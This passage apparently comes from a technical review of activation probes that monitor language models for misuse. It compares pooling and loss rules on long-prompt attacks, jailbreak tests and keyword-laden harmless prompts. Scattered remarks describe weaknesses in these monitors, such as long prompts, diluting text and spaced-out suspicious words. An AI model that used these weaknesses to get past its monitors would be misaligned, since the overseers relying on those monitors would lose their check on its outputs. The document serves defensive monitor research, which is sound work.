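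Rolling attention with rolling pooling is less risky, since the errors of its median, chosen and best probes are within half a percentage point of each other. Kramár and colleagues therefore selected it for further experiments, even though the version that used hardmax in the test had a slightly lower error.

They also resampled the seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole procedure. The selected probe beat standard attention in more than 99.6% of the resamples and MultiMax in more than 99.9%. It beat its own hardmax version in 48% and the design from the automated search in 51%, so these three are effectively tied.

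The error bars for probes cover only the variation between seeds, not the uncertainty from having only a few hundred long test prompts. The language models ran once without random sampling, so their error bars cover only the uncertainty from the limited size of the test sets. The rolling attention probe with hardmax had an error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperformed all the language models.

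The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. On short public classification tasks, the same training code gave a linear probe a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. The researchers attribute the gap to settings tuned for much larger probes. Poor training could have raised the mean-pooled linear probe's overall error, but it doesn't explain why the probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones.

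### How the error weights affect the ranking

An attention probe that misses 88% of long attacks has a lower overall error than a MultiMax probe that misses 0.4%, because the overall error gives much more weight to false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts than to missed attacks. The published figures match a formula that averages the rates within each of three groups of test sets, then takes a weighted average of the groups. The weights are 50 for ordinary harmless prompts (two sets), 5 for attacks (five sets) and 2 for the remaining group. Under this formula, one extra percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts adds 0.44 points to the overall error, 25 times as much as one extra point of missed long attacks, which adds 0.018.

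MultiMax's 7.76% false positive rate on long prompts accounts for 3.4 of its 5.35 points, while missed long attacks account for only 1.5 of standard attention's 3.53 points. With the same thresholds, the two probes would tie if an ordinary false alarm counted about 4.6 times as much as a miss, instead of ten times.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. They publish both sets of results. With the original weight, standard attention comes third, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite missing 92% of long attacks. The linear mean misses all of them and still ranks above MultiMax, which misses 3.9%. Rolling attention does well with both weights, though with the original weight its threshold is stricter and it misses 10% of long attacks.

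A heavy penalty on false alarms makes sense when attacks are rare and every flag disrupts a user. But an attacker can choose to send a long prompt, which is an obvious way to evade a monitor that misses nearly all attacks in long prompts. The average over five attack sets largely hides this weakness.

### An automated search for better designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and builds on the ones that score best. Starting from a simple attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs.

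An early winner was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head instead of a plain sum. The best final design multiplies each value by a learned gate that is always positive, then takes both the maximum and the minimum over all tokens in each dimension. A last linear layer combines the two sets of numbers. Including the minimum lets the strongest negative value affect the classification, while an ordinary maximum would ignore it.

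The early design missed 7.79% of long attacks and flagged 1.11% of long harmless prompts. The final design missed 4.76% and flagged 1.72%, with an overall error of 2.53%. Both did far better on long prompts than the attention probe the search started from.

The probes were trained only on shorter prompts, but the feedback that guided the search included results on some long ones, with a weight of 40 for false alarms and 4 for misses. So the search supports maximum-like rules for long prompts, but it doesn't show that short prompts alone would have led to them. The researchers later retrained the designs on the same data as the other probes. They also point out that the designs did well with another model and on other tasks, which suggests that the long-prompt feedback didn't distort the comparison much.

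Gains during the search also overstated the final improvement. The researchers report that the search closed about half the gap between the starting probe and perfect performance. In the main results, the error is 3.53% for attention and 2.53% for the final design, a reduction of a little over a quarter. They think some early progress came from lucky seeds, and they reduced this effect by testing each design with several seeds.

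On short public datasets, the pooling rule made little difference. Across nine tasks, the final AlphaEvolve design and standard attention both had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for rolling attention and 0.976 for rolling attention with hardmax at test time. On this evidence, windows would not help an operator who never receives long prompts.

### Training on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues also trained the standard attention probe on long prompts. The probe then missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long harmless prompts. Its overall error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe. Attention pooling can therefore find a short request among a million tokens. The bound on softmax weights applies only when query values stay within a fixed range, and training on long prompts can widen that range enough for the relevant tokens to get much more weight than the others.

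Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations of a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the full dataset doesn't fit on the accelerators, even in a large cluster, so the team had to write software to move data in and out during training. Rolling attention came within 0.3 percentage points without training on long prompts, and that gap may be no larger than the variation between seeds.

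### A recurrent state instead of an average

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues replace the average over tokens with a memory that the probe updates as it processes the text. They built the probe at Reflection AI for the company's Beam model and compared it with attention pooling on long conversations in which a model uses software tools.

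Kramár and colleagues show that attention pooling can also run one token at a time. If Aₜ is the weighted average after t tokens, vₜ the new token's value and sₜ its query value, then

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Aₜ₋₁), with βₜ = e^(sₜ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₜ))

This looks like an EMA, except that an EMA's step size is fixed at α, while the step size βₜ here depends on the total weight of all earlier tokens. If all query values are equal, βₜ is 1/t, so the 100,000th token moves the average by only 0.001% of the distance to its own value.

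The recurrent probe uses a minGRU, a simple kind of recurrent network, with a state of 128 numbers. Each number follows the rule

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜcₜ

where the probe computes both the new content cₜ and the gate gₜ from the current token. A gate near 0 keeps the old memory, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. In effect this is an EMA with a learned step size for each token and each number in the state. The step doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, so a harmful request can change the state as easily after 100,000 tokens as after 100. A final linear layer turns the state into a token score.

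Alfano and colleagues still use a maximum to classify each conversation. They divide the conversation into passages, such as one request or one action by the model, and give each passage its highest token score. They flag the conversation if any passage exceeds its threshold, with separate thresholds for requests and for the model's output. Their attention probe averages over everything read so far at each token, and its scores then go through the same steps. A third probe scores each token from that token's activation alone, so it is the closest to plain hardmax pooling.

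The main test has 6,282 conversations with a median length of 19,200 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000. Partial AUROC in the table covers false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1% and 5% settings use thresholds that flag about 1% and 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| Result | Recurrent | Attention | Single-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial AUROC, passages | 0.884 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
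| Harmful passages caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 88.4% | 83.3% |
| Harmless passages flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Partial AUROC, conversations | 0.950 | 0.930 | 0.939 |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 93.0% | 92.7% |

The recurrent probe's advantage over attention pooling is large for passages and small for whole conversations. A harmful conversation in this test contains about nine harmful passages on average, and a probe needs to catch only one. This is much easier than finding the single request in a million tokens of code.

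Attention pooling flagged the largest number of harmless passages, possibly because its average stays high after a harmful request, even if the model then refuses. The recurrent probe's gate can clear its memory at that point, but it didn't always do so. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless passages in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of those in entirely harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages, and many seemed to contain harmful content missed by the language model that labelled them.

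Three other designs came close to the recurrent probe on passages, with partial AUROCs of 0.871 to 0.878. One of them used full attention, in which the query depends on the current token instead of being fixed. The attention probe may therefore be weak more because of its fixed query than because of its softmax weights. However, the computation for full attention grows with the square of the text length.

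Attention pooling caught the most attacks on single requests from CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests by Meta. These prompts have no long history to dilute the evidence. At the 5% setting, attention pooling caught 81.1% of attacks, compared with 78.7% for the recurrent probe and 74.6% for the single-token probe, but it also flagged slightly more harmless requests than either. Its 2.4-point lead over the recurrent probe is about twice the standard error of either figure.

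The probes' ranking changed again on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. At the 5% setting, attention pooling flagged 1.62% of the sessions, the single-token probe 0.65% and the recurrent probe 0.56%. At the 1% setting, each flagged at most three sessions.

Every method got worse at finding harmful passages as more text preceded them. The recurrent probe performed best at every length, but only 29 conversations had a harmful passage after 128,000 or more tokens. Longer conversations also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause of the decline.

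These results don't show that a recurrent state beats the rolling attention probe. Alfano and colleagues' attention probe had one head and no windows, and they note that their baselines don't reproduce other developers' systems. The recurrent and single-token probes performed about equally when trained on 10,000 labelled passages, and the recurrent one did better only with more, up to about a million. Kramár and colleagues had 3,175 training examples, so a recurrent probe might not have helped them.

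## Experiments on the rule used in training

Several of the probes in these long-prompt tests used one rule in training and another to classify the test prompts. The training rule matters because it determines which tokens change the probe's weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of the training rule by varying the loss function of a linear probe and measuring how many jailbreaks got past it.

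### Scores, losses and decisions

A developer can apply a rule to the token scores or the token losses during training, or to the token scores at decision time.

The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues pools the token scores during training and computes one loss for the whole text. This loss is the cross-entropy, which for a pooled score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)) if the text is harmful and ln(1 + e^s) if it is harmless. The loss is close to 0 when s is far from 0 with the correct sign, about 0.69 when s is 0, and roughly |s| when s is far from 0 with the wrong sign.

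Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compute a loss at every position and take a weighted average of the losses. Kramár and colleagues tested an EMA probe that is trained with the plain mean and uses the maximum of the moving average only at decision time.

Suppose a harmful text has two tokens that score 4 and −4. Averaging the scores gives 0, and the loss is 0.69. Averaging the two tokens' losses gives (0.02 + 4.02)/2 = 2.02. With the same weights, the average of the losses is never lower than the loss of the average score, because cross-entropy is convex in the score.

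If training averages the token scores, it pushes both scores up equally, and the high score can make up for the low one. If training averages the losses, it pushes the low score up about 55 times as strongly as the high one. Averaging losses with equal weights amounts to copying the text's label onto every token. Softmax weights at a temperature of 1 remove most of the upward push on the low score, because they give that token only 0.03% of the weight.

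Changing the pooling rule at decision time can't correct weights that were trained for a different rule. In the long-prompt tests, hardmax gave a much higher overall error with a probe trained for attention pooling than with one trained for hardmax.

### A sliding mean and a softmax-weighted loss

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the first part of their method the sliding window mean, or SWiM. The probe gives each token a score zₜ, and training replaces it with the average of the latest 16 scores:

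z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

Averaging scores over a window reduces the influence of one token with an extreme score. If the other 15 tokens in a 16-token window each score −3, that token would have to score 93 to raise the average to 3.

The second part is the loss. At each position from the 16th onwards, training computes the cross-entropy ℓₜ between the smoothed score z̄ₜ and the label of the whole exchange. It then averages these losses with softmax weights:

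wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (e^(z̄₁₆/τ) + … + e^(z̄ₙ/τ))

L = w₁₆ℓ₁₆ + … + wₙℓₙ

Here n is the number of tokens and τ is the temperature, which works as in softmax pooling. The researchers set τ to 1. For texts shorter than 16 tokens, they average the available scores and compute a single loss during training.

At decision time, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the sliding mean to save memory. The researchers didn't try the exponential average in training. The tokens in both averages would have the same average age if the exponential average used α = 2/17, or about 0.12.

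### Two texts with the same opening

The softmax weights address a problem with labels that describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one becomes harmful. The shared tokens have identical activations in both, because each activation depends only on the text so far. So the probe must give these tokens the same scores, even though one exchange is labeled harmful and the other harmless.

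When the two labels have equal weight, they pull the opening's scores in opposite directions, and the total loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues consider this prediction wrong because the opening is harmless.

A small example shows how softmax weights change the result. Each text has four positions, and the first two are the shared opening. In the harmful text, the last two positions have smoothed scores of 3, and in the harmless text they have scores of −3. The table compares two possible scores for the opening:

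| Weights | Score of the opening | Loss, harmful text | Loss, harmless text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Equal | −3 | 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | −3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A probe that scores the opening as harmless has more than twice the loss of one that gives it a neutral score when the weights are equal, but only about one seventh of the loss with softmax weights. Softmax gives each opening position scored −3 in the harmful text a weight of only 0.1%, so its large error adds little to the loss.

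The probe would still incur a loss if it scored every position as harmless. If all four positions of the harmful text scored −3, they would have equal weights, and the loss would be 3.05.

The same weights penalize confident false alarms heavily. If a harmless text has 1,000 positions, one with a smoothed score of 3 and the rest with −3, the false alarm raises the loss from 0.049 to 0.052 with equal weights, but to 0.91 with softmax weights. The larger penalty suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm stops the whole reply.

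Weighting positions by the absolute value of the score wouldn't work as well. In the harmful text, scores of −3 and 3 would get equal weights, and the loss would again be 1.55.

If training also differentiates the weights, the derivative of L with respect to z̄ₜ is wₜ(ℓ′ₜ + (ℓₜ − L)/τ), where ℓ′ₜ is the slope of the loss at that position. This derivative is positive for the opening of the harmful text, which scores −3, so training lowers the opening's score further. If training treats the weights as constants, it still raises the score, but the gradient is about 1/200 as large as it would be with equal weights.

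### When 0.5 is the right answer

*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that update their predictions as a text unfolds. A classifier trained with equal weights at every position learns to estimate the probability of the final label given the text so far. If half of the exchanges with a certain opening turn harmful, then 0.5 is the correct prediction at that opening for a probe meant to forecast how the exchange will end.

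They also show that a calibrated forecast must equal the average of the forecasts one step later. The softmax-weighted probe in the example doesn't meet this condition. It gives the opening a 5% probability of harm, but its next predictions are 95% in one exchange and 5% in the other, which average 50%. Its score is closer to an estimate of whether harmful content has already appeared.

That judgement is more useful for deciding when to stop a reply. But an operator could also set a forecasting probe's threshold well above 0.5, so undecided openings need not cause false alarms. The bigger problem may be that a linear probe has only one weight vector, so training it to predict from the opening how an exchange will end may make it worse at recognising harmful content.

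### What the ablations found

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested both parts of the method on a probe that reads activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on about a quarter of their exchange data, because more examples didn't improve the probe. The labels were harmfulness scores from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

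The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed training data. The researchers cut exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens and set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An attack counted as successful if a language model graded the reply as harmful and the probe never flagged it. This measure may underestimate the success rate, because a reply can reveal harmful information before the probe stops it.

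The probe with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let the most attacks through. Adding either one reduced that number, and adding both reduced it the most. The paper shows these comparisons in a bar chart, and its text gives a number only for the full method with all layers, which had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

If that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 attacks succeeded, and the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

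The researchers say that smoothing helps because genuinely harmful content should produce high scores over several tokens in a row. Smoothing may also help because it makes training more like the evaluation, which used a moving average. A probe trained without smoothing was trained to produce good individual scores, but was then evaluated on averages. The ablation doesn't separate these explanations.

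Performance improved as the window grew from one token to about 16, then got worse. Message B, with eight tokens at 3 and the rest at −2, shows why a long window can perform worse. Its highest window average is 0.5 with 16 tokens but −1.4 with 64. The best length probably depends on how long the harmful passages are, and detailed answers about weapons may be longer than harmful passages in other domains.

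The WildChat threshold also gives little information about false alarms on technical subjects. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned language models used for comparison did.

The method's advantage may depend on the kind of text. He et al., who later replaced the softmax weights with top-k pooling, also trained the original version on open models. On the high-stakes test sets of McKenzie et al., it did slightly worse than the best probe that reads the whole text before deciding. He et al. suggest this is because these texts are shorter, averaging about 300 tokens compared with about 3,000 for the weapons-related exchanges, and because "high-stakes" is defined more loosely.

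### Cumulative maximum

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compared their loss with two older ones from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, who trained language models as streaming classifiers. The cumulative maximum replaces the probability at each position with the highest probability so far:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

This copies what happens when a monitor stops a reply. The stop can't be undone, so a high score early in a harmless text counts as an error at every later position.

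The formula only partly solves the problem of shared openings. Suppose an opening of a positions leads to a harmful ending in one text and a harmless ending in the other, and both endings have b positions. If the harmful ending gets high scores and the harmless one gets low scores, the opening score is the highest so far throughout the harmless text. It therefore counts at a + b positions there, but only at a positions in the harmful text. The loss is lowest when the opening has a probability of

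a/(2a + b)

In the four-position example, this is 1/3 instead of 1/2. If the opening has 100 positions and the ending has 900, it is 9%. As the ending gets longer, the probe gets closer to classifying the opening as harmless.

Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved their classifiers but could make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring position receives a gradient. They therefore changed the loss gradually:

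pₜ = (1 − ω)σ(zₜ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

The number ω starts at 0, so every position receives a gradient, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training, a schedule called annealing.

For the linear probe, both versions did worse than the softmax-weighted loss, even though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied the same smoothing to all three. This doesn't contradict the earlier result from Sharma and colleagues, who compared the maximum with unweighted losses and trained whole language models.

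*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a similar schedule with more detailed labels, which mark names, dates and other items that a model has invented. The maximum covers only the tokens of one marked item. Finding the right token among these few is much easier than finding it in a whole exchange. In "born in 2002", for example, the probe can learn to give a high score only to the final digits.

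### Why hardmax learns little from each text

If a probe trains with hardmax on the scores of a whole text, only the highest-scoring token has a nonzero derivative. For a linear probe, one training step changes the weights by

Δw = η(y − σ(S))x

where η is the step size, y is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, S is the highest score and x is that token's activation. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the other 999 activations have no effect on this step.

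Early in training, the highest-scoring token may be irrelevant, such as "please" in a harmful request. The training step raises that token's score, which makes it more likely to be the highest again. Harmless texts with the same word can correct the error, but not if the word happens to appear only in harmful training texts. Training works better on harmless texts, because after it lowers the highest score, another token becomes the highest and has its score lowered next.

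Wang and colleagues compared pooling rules by training sound detectors on about 50,000 recordings. The detector trained with hardmax found 27.7% of the one-second segments with a target sound, compared with 48.5% for the mean and 48.6% for softmax, but it also raised fewer false alarms. For whole recordings, its F1 score, which combines missed sounds and false alarms, was 45.3%, compared with 50.0% for the mean and 48.5% for softmax.

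With a larger network trained on two million recordings, the F1 scores on the same task were 52.6% for hardmax, 53.8% for the mean and 52.3% for softmax. Hardmax was still worse at locating sounds. So more data or a larger network may make up for hardmax's sparse gradient when the task is to classify whole recordings. Probes for harmful text often have only a few thousand training examples, but they also have far fewer weights to learn.

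A linear probe also has the advantage that all tokens share one weight vector, so a training step that raises the score of one harmful token also raises the score of every token whose activation points in a similar direction. Training with hardmax can therefore work, as the long-prompt tests showed, but the results may depend heavily on the random seed. Kramár and colleagues found that test errors varied much more between seeds for designs that used hardmax at decision time. Some of those designs were trained with other rules, so sparse gradients can't be the only cause of the variation.

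Using more than one maximum spreads the gradient over several tokens or windows. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for the written reasoning of language models, averages the probabilities of the two highest-scoring windows, so two windows receive a gradient from the classification loss. Fujikawa and Sato's detector takes a separate maximum for each feature of the activation vectors. Its parameter count implies 256 features, so up to 256 tokens can receive a gradient from one text. The detector's good results at detecting false statements therefore don't show that hardmax over token scores would train as well.

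### How softmax can settle on one token

Softmax gives every token some gradient, but training on a harmful text raises the high scores, which increases those tokens' weight and their share of the next update.

Softmax also gets sharper as the norm of the probe's weight vector grows, so a probe that starts with small weights trains almost like the mean at first and more like hardmax later. A higher temperature delays this change. With the sliding mean, a loss that depends on a single window still trains the probe on 16 tokens.

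Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, saw a similar problem in a much smaller setting. They trained language models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters on synthetic stories, then trained probes on about 250,000 stories to identify properties such as topic and style. They compared three ways of pooling the activations, where p is a learned vector and xₜ is the activation of token t:

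| Pooling | Weight of token t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/n | Below the others, probably because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens |
| Softmax | e^(p·xₜ) / (e^(p·x₁) + … + e^(p·xₙ)) | Often settled on a single token |
| Plain weighted | p·xₜ/n | Best by far |

The softmax version is attention pooling, because the vector that sets the weights is separate from the classifier that follows. A token with p·x = 10 has ten times the weight of a token with p·x = 1 in the plain version, and about 8,100 times the weight with softmax. The plain weights can also be negative and don't have to add up to 1, so the result isn't an average.

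Finke and colleagues mention this comparison briefly and give no accuracy figures. Their labels also favour rules that use many tokens, since a topic such as underwater adventures usually runs through a whole story. A probe that relies on one token would be at less of a disadvantage if the label depended on a single short request.

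## Tests on harmless text that contains alarming words

The training rule may also affect which harmless texts a probe flags. He and colleagues argue that softmax and hardmax let a few technical terms decide the result, so a probe flags a biologist's question because it names a pathogen. They note that probes for biological and chemical weapons kept making this mistake even though developers had trained them on plenty of harmless scientific text. They therefore partly blame how training combines the scores, and propose a rule that averages several high-scoring windows.

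### Averaging the eight highest windows

The method keeps the 16-token sliding mean of SWiM but replaces its softmax-weighted loss. He and colleagues average the K = 8 highest window scores and compute one loss for the whole text:

S = (z̄₍₁₎ + … + z̄₍₈₎)/8

The idea is that a harmful text needs several high-scoring windows to get a high overall score, while training on a harmless text lowers the scores of its eight highest-scoring windows.

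The second part of the method is a penalty on uneven scores. Each window gets a weight pₜ = σ(z̄ₜ/2), which is 0.82 for a window that scores 3 and 0.27 for one that scores −2. With μ as the weighted mean of the window scores, the penalty is their weighted variance:

V = Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

Training adds 0.01 × V to the loss for harmless texts only. A harmful exchange may have evidence in several separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up, and the researchers found that penalising variance in such exchanges suppressed real signals.

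They describe the penalty as favouring evidence that forms a continuous passage, but it discourages high peaks on a low background wherever the peaks are, because V doesn't depend on the order of the windows. Its strength also depends on the scale of the scores, since variance grows with the square of the scale. If message A were a harmless training text, V would be about 0.04 and the penalty 0.0004, compared with a classification loss of 0.20. The penalty could matter much more for a probe with widely spread scores.

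### Results on biology and chemistry

He et al. trained linear probes on activations from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For biology, they averaged results over two test sets. One combines about 7,000 attacks with 11,000 harmless chatbot conversations from WildChat. The other, Bio-Conv, is an in-house collection of biology conversations, some of which violate policy. For chemistry, they compared 895 attacks with harmless texts from seven sources, including exam questions and ordinary conversations about chemistry.

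The table gives log-space AUROC as a percentage. "Rolling attention" is the windowed attention probe that did well on very long prompts.

| Training rule | Biology, Llama | Biology, Qwen | Biology, Gemma | Chemistry, Llama | Chemistry, Qwen | Chemistry, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 56.50 | 55.23 | 73.20 | 70.11 | 68.03 | 72.41 |
| SWiM | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
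| SWiM with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 | 79.30 | 74.37 | 77.29 |
| Top-k windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top-k windows with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

Changing from SWiM to top-k windows added 12 to 17 points on biology, and the penalty added another 2 to 3. On chemistry, top-k windows added only 1 to 2 points and the penalty less than one. The top-k probes' chemistry scores on Llama had a standard deviation of almost 3 points between training runs, so the gain there could be chance. Chemistry scores improved on all three models, though, and the full method stayed about 3.5 points ahead of SWiM on the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Applying the penalty to harmful texts as well removed its benefit.

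Eight windows worked better than four or 16. The researchers measured this on the test sets themselves, so the comparison with SWiM may slightly favour their method.

For chemistry, the choice of activations mattered more than the pooling rule. Most earlier probes read the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Switching to the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, the small neural networks inside each layer, raised the full method's score by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma.

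Bio-Conv accounts for about four fifths of the biology gain on Qwen and nearly all of it on Gemma. On the other biology set, which contains attacks and WildChat conversations, the full method raised the score from 86.66 to 94.07 on Qwen and from 94.18 to 95.24 on Gemma. The biology figure is the average of the two sets, so on Bio-Conv the full method must have raised SWiM's score from about 35 to 67 on Qwen and from about 47 to 74 on Gemma.

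A few texts also have a large effect on the chemistry average. One of its seven sources, SmolInstruct, has 50 harmless texts, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2%. About 65% of the logarithmic FPR axis lies below 2%, and performance in that range depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring harmless text. SmolInstruct contributes about a third of the chemistry gain over SWiM on Llama.

### The 35.55% figure

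The paper's headline result is a 35.55% improvement in the TPR at an FPR of 1%. This appears to compare the full method with SWiM on Llama alone, averaged over the two biology sets, because two figures published alongside it match that comparison. The reported gain of 16.80 in log-space AUROC is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 in the table, and the reported baseline AUROC of 97.40% is SWiM's biology average on Llama.

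The 35.55% improvement could be in percentage points or a relative increase. The 16.80 is in points, but the abstract describes the 35.55% as an improvement "relative to strong streaming baselines", and the paper shows the detection rates only in a chart. If SWiM caught half of the harmful texts, the new method would catch 85.6% if the improvement is in points and 67.8% if it is relative.

### Eight windows, one word

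The eight windows being averaged may not provide independent evidence, because neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. Each token belongs to 16 windows unless it is near the start or end of the text.

In message A, the high token appears in 16 windows, and each scores (6 − 30)/16 = −1.5. All eight windows in the average can therefore contain the same word, so the message scores −1.5. In message B, nine windows contain all eight high tokens. Each scores (24 − 16)/16 = 0.5, so the message also scores 0.5.

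Suppose message B is part of a longer text and its high-scoring tokens are at least 16 positions apart. No window contains more than one of them, so the best windows score (3 − 30)/16 = −1.69. The text then ranks below message A, even though it has eight high-scoring tokens.

The next table compares this rule with taking only the highest window and with averaging the eight highest windows that don't overlap. The last rule needs a text of at least 128 tokens, so all three messages are padded to 200 tokens with more scores of −2.

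| Message | Highest window | Top 8 windows | Top 8 without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one token at 6 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.94 |
| B, eight neighbouring tokens at 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.69 |
| B, the same tokens far apart | −1.69 | −1.69 | −1.69 |

The first two rules give identical scores. On a flat background, this is true for any run of up to nine high tokens, because at least eight windows contain the whole run. Real backgrounds vary, so the scores would differ somewhat in practice, but top-8 pooling over these windows reduces the effect of an isolated word hardly more than taking the highest window does. Most of the protection comes from the 16-token average, which SWiM also uses.

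The rule gives a higher result when high scores are close together. Without overlap, the two versions of message B would tie, but a concentrated request would then score only 0.25 points above message A. Attackers could also exploit the rule's dependence on closeness. He and colleagues warn that an attacker could dilute the signal by adding harmless text, which would work here if the text spaced out the suspicious words.

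Raising K to 16 wouldn't help with isolated words either. Message A would still score −1.5, because 16 windows contain its high token, while the concentrated version of B would fall from 0.5 to 0.19. This fits the finding that 16 windows did worse than eight.

### Why top-k windows may still train better

If the rule treats an isolated word much as a maximum does, something else must explain the large biology gain. He and colleagues say that SWiM's softmax weights concentrate on a single high-scoring window. Whether they do depends on the spread of the window scores and the length of the text. Their biology and chemistry exchanges average about 3,000 tokens.

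Suppose the eight high tokens of message B occur in a harmful exchange of that length. The nine windows that contain all eight tokens score 2.5 points above the background. With SWiM's temperature of 1, these nine windows together get about 3.5% of the weight. Almost all the rest goes to ordinary windows, so training raises the scores of ordinary text in harmful exchanges. Top-8 pooling gives all the weight to eight of the nine windows, however long the exchange is.

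In this example, top-k pooling helps because it is more concentrated than softmax, which is the opposite of the researchers' explanation. If window scores differed by ten points or more, softmax would also be concentrated, and their explanation would be more plausible. Measuring how SWiM distributes its weights on real exchanges would help decide between the two explanations.

The ablation also changes both the weights and the stage at which averaging happens. SWiM averages losses, whereas the new method averages scores and then computes a single loss. Computing one loss from a softmax-weighted average of the window scores would separate the two effects.

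### The decision at test time

The top-8 average needs the complete text, so He and colleagues use it only in training. At test time, they use an exponential moving average that gives the newest value a weight of 0.1. In their analysis of individual examples, they score each harmful text by its highest smoothed value, so the decision still uses a maximum.

The paper describes two versions of the smoothing. The method section applies the moving average to the 16-token window scores, and the analysis of examples applies it directly to the token scores. Under the first version, message A scores about −1.59 and message B about −0.15. Both scores are lower than under the second version, but the ranking is the same.

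The researchers also tried weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for the newest value. Performance fell with each increase, with both SWiM and their own method. A larger weight makes the average follow single tokens more closely, so this is fairly direct evidence that isolated high scores cause errors. The result also suggests that developers can reduce the problem without retraining a probe. The best weight might be lower than 0.1, the smallest value tested.

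### The keyword test

He and colleagues built a separate test for false alarms caused by single terms. They collected about 64 biology keywords, including dangerous pathogens and toxins, and wrote 12 templates for harmless contexts such as crossword clues, typo corrections, translations and code comments. A language model wrote a prompt for each pair of keyword and context. A second model rated each prompt from 1 to 5 for how suspicious it was, and the researchers kept the 448 prompts rated 1.

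Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology test. The full method came second on both models, although it beat SWiM by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 points on Qwen. If isolated keywords were the main weakness of the other rules, a method designed to ignore them should have clearly ranked first here.

These gains are in plain AUROC, so they can't be compared directly with the 16.80 points in the main results, which are in log-space AUROC. On the main biology test, the full method's lead over SWiM in plain AUROC was only 0.81 points on Llama and 0.70 on Qwen. Its lead was therefore larger on the keyword prompts, as expected from the researchers' explanation.

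Plain AUROC is also a poor measure of performance at the low false positive rates that matter for a monitor. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two ways of fitting a direction for harmful requests on 12 small models. Their average AUROCs were 0.982 and 0.975, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one caught 79.7% of harmful prompts and the other 70.6%. A lead of 1.53 points on the keyword test could likewise mean a large or a small difference at a strict threshold.

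The selection of prompts probably made the test easier. The templates and keywords give 768 combinations, so about 320 candidates were left out of the final set. The rating step removed any prompt that looked even slightly suspicious, and a real monitor is most likely to raise a false alarm on those prompts.

A fine-tuned language model that answers yes or no also did worse on the keyword prompts, by a similar amount. It doesn't pool token scores, so pooling can't be the only reason keywords cause errors.

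Another experiment tested harmful requests with no recognisable keywords. The researchers encoded requests with five simple ciphers and fine-tuned Llama to read them, but didn't retrain the probes. The full method reached AUROCs of 97.1% to 98.9%, and ordinary softmax pooling reached 96.6% to 98.8%. Before the fine-tuning, both were much closer to chance. The probes therefore respond to what the model has decoded rather than to particular spellings. They could still be responding to the idea of a pathogen in any context, because the encoded requests keep their original topic.

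### Fictional diseases, games and expert conversations

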